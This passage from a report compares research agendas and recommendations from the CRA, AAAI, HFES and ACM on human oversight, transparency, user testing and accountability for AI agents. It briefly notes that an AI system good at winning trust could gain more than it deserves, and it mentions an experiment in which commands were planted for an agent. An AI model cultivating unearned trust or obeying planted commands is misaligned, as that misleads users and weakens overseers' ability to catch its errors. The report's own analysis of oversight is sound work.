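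One of the roadmap's goals, that AI systems "understand how to seek the trust of their users", now looks mistaken because a system that is good at winning trust could win more than it deserves. The roadmap's health example similarly held that patients must come to trust the systems that assist them. The roadmap partly guards against excessive trust by asking for protection from manipulation and for users to be able to recognise and correct undesirable behaviour.

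The CCC returned to the subject in 2025 with roundtables of AI researchers, initially AAAI Fellows. The CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) complements the AAAI panel's work, but it presents its authors' ideas, not those of the researchers they consulted.

The other early list is a 2021 report from the US National Academies on the state of the art and research needs in human-AI teaming. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), whose members study how people work with machines, cites it on subjects including bias, information about a system's current reliability, tests with representative users, and training. Some subjects from a review of research needs therefore now appear in recommendations for developers.

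One idea discussed at a later National Academies workshop was a shared vocabulary for describing harms and incidents (*Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management*, 2025). Without one, two companies can't usefully compare their records if one logs a split hotel bill as a "user error" and the other logs it as an "agent failure".

### What human factors specialists want developers to do

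The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) has more than 3,000 members, and its Executive Council decides its official positions. The council's statement on AI, *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* (2023), treats the effect of AI on the people who interact with it as a critical and immediate concern. In 2025, HFES sent eleven recommendations to the US government, which was preparing an AI action plan. *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership* (2025) draws on over 40 years of existing work to propose rules for developers, but doesn't ask for more research.

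Four of the recommendations apply to all AI systems. Developers should label AI output and identify its sources, mark fabricated content as fake, expose and eliminate bias, and accept liability for how their systems perform. The other seven apply to uses that affect people's safety, such as driving and healthcare, and to systems that operate autonomously.

HFES distinguishes explanation from transparency, two terms that AI researchers often use interchangeably. An explanation tells people why a system made a recommendation, usually after the fact. Transparency means showing people, while the system runs, how well it can handle the current situation and how reliable its data are. In the expenses example, an explanation might be that the agent classed a dinner as client entertainment because four people attended. Transparency would mean warning the employee that the receipt is blurred and the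 amount may be wrong.

The most demanding recommendation is that representative users should have to show, in realistic conditions, that they can notice when the AI is failing and take over in time to prevent an accident. The test must allow for distraction and low vigilance. Suppose a hospital agent releases medication orders five minutes after preparing them. If a tired pharmacist takes three minutes to notice a wrong dose, one to work out what happened and two to cancel the order, the order goes out a minute too early and the system fails the test, even though the pharmacist noticed the error. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands measured whether people noticed a danger, but not whether they could recover from a failure already under way.

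HFES also wants evidence that safety-critical systems are at least as safe as manual work, both when the AI is reliable and when it fails. This standard is much stricter than good average performance. If developers applied it to agents, they would need to publish how often people catch serious errors, which few have measured.

Other recommendations are harder to defend for agents. HFES wants systems to show their confidence in each assessment, but an agent's stated confidence is often unreliable. It also wants developers to retrain users after every software update. This makes sense for an aircraft, but a company may update an online agent so often that users would ignore the training.

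HFES's recommendation on liability goes further than the EU's AI Act, which divides duties between the provider and the deployer. HFES argues that users shouldn't be held responsible for a system whose limits they can't know, which is similar to Elish's argument about the moral crumple zone. But the recommendation mentions only developers, and an employer who switches off an agent's safeguards also contributes to the harm.

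### ACM on accountability

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals and researchers, has addressed agents through policy committees. Its Europe Technology Policy Committee published a brief, announced in ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe*. The committee advises the European Commission and other public bodies, drawing on the expertise of ACM Europe Council members.

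In 2026 ACM's Technology Policy Council published another brief, on agents that act without step-by-step approval. The council's main concern is who is accountable for what they do. According to Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*, the council concluded that two recent US efforts leave this partly unresolved: a White House policy framework and guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five allied agencies published on May 1, 2026. The concern is more urgent if agents are already common, and in a 2025 survey of more than 500 technology leaders, 48 percent said they were adopting or deploying them.

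### Where the bodies agree and differ

| Document | Speaks for | Type | Main priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA roadmap, 2019 | Its authors | Research agenda | Natural collaboration, explanation, trustworthy systems |
| AAAI panel, 2025 | The panel members | Research agenda | Better evaluation, formal guarantees, transparent teams of agents |
| HFES submission, 2025 | The society | Recommendations for practice | User testing, live reliability information, training, developer liability |
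| ACM council brief, 2026 | A policy council | Policy brief | Accountability for what agents do |

Explanation or transparency matters to the first three. AAAI's panel and HFES want tests that include users. They also share ACM's concern about responsibility, although the panel treats it as an open question and HFES proposes an answer.

The AAAI panel and HFES differ most on what needs to change. The panel mainly wants to improve the AI system through better designs, formal checks and better tests. HFES assumes that systems will keep failing and wants proof that people can cope with those failures. The evidence on approval prompts and traces supports HFES's caution, but a person who can't keep up with an agent also needs the automated checks the panel wants.

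Each organisation also tends to recommend the work its members do. HFES says its profession has done user testing for over 80 years. In a separate submission to the government, AAAI (2025) asked for basic research funding across many approaches to AI, because researchers once underrated neural networks. These interests help explain why the lists differ so much, though they don't make the advice wrong.

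None of these groups asks for research on job design, such as how many agents one person should supervise, how long a session should last or what authority an overseer needs. HFES comes closest, by rejecting systems that require people to perform beyond human limits. The AAAI panel writes about agents that work with other agents, and HFES writes about people who supervise a machine, but neither asks how a person can supervise a chain of agents that belong to different companies.

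The choice of disciplines may be one reason. In the AAAI survey, 95 percent of respondents expressed interest in multidisciplinary research. The panel says AI researchers should work with psychologists, sociologists, philosophers and economists, but it doesn't list human factors specialists. In its evaluation chapter, the panel calls for methods that take account of human users, but all nine works cited there are about AI benchmarks and research methods, not how people supervise machines.
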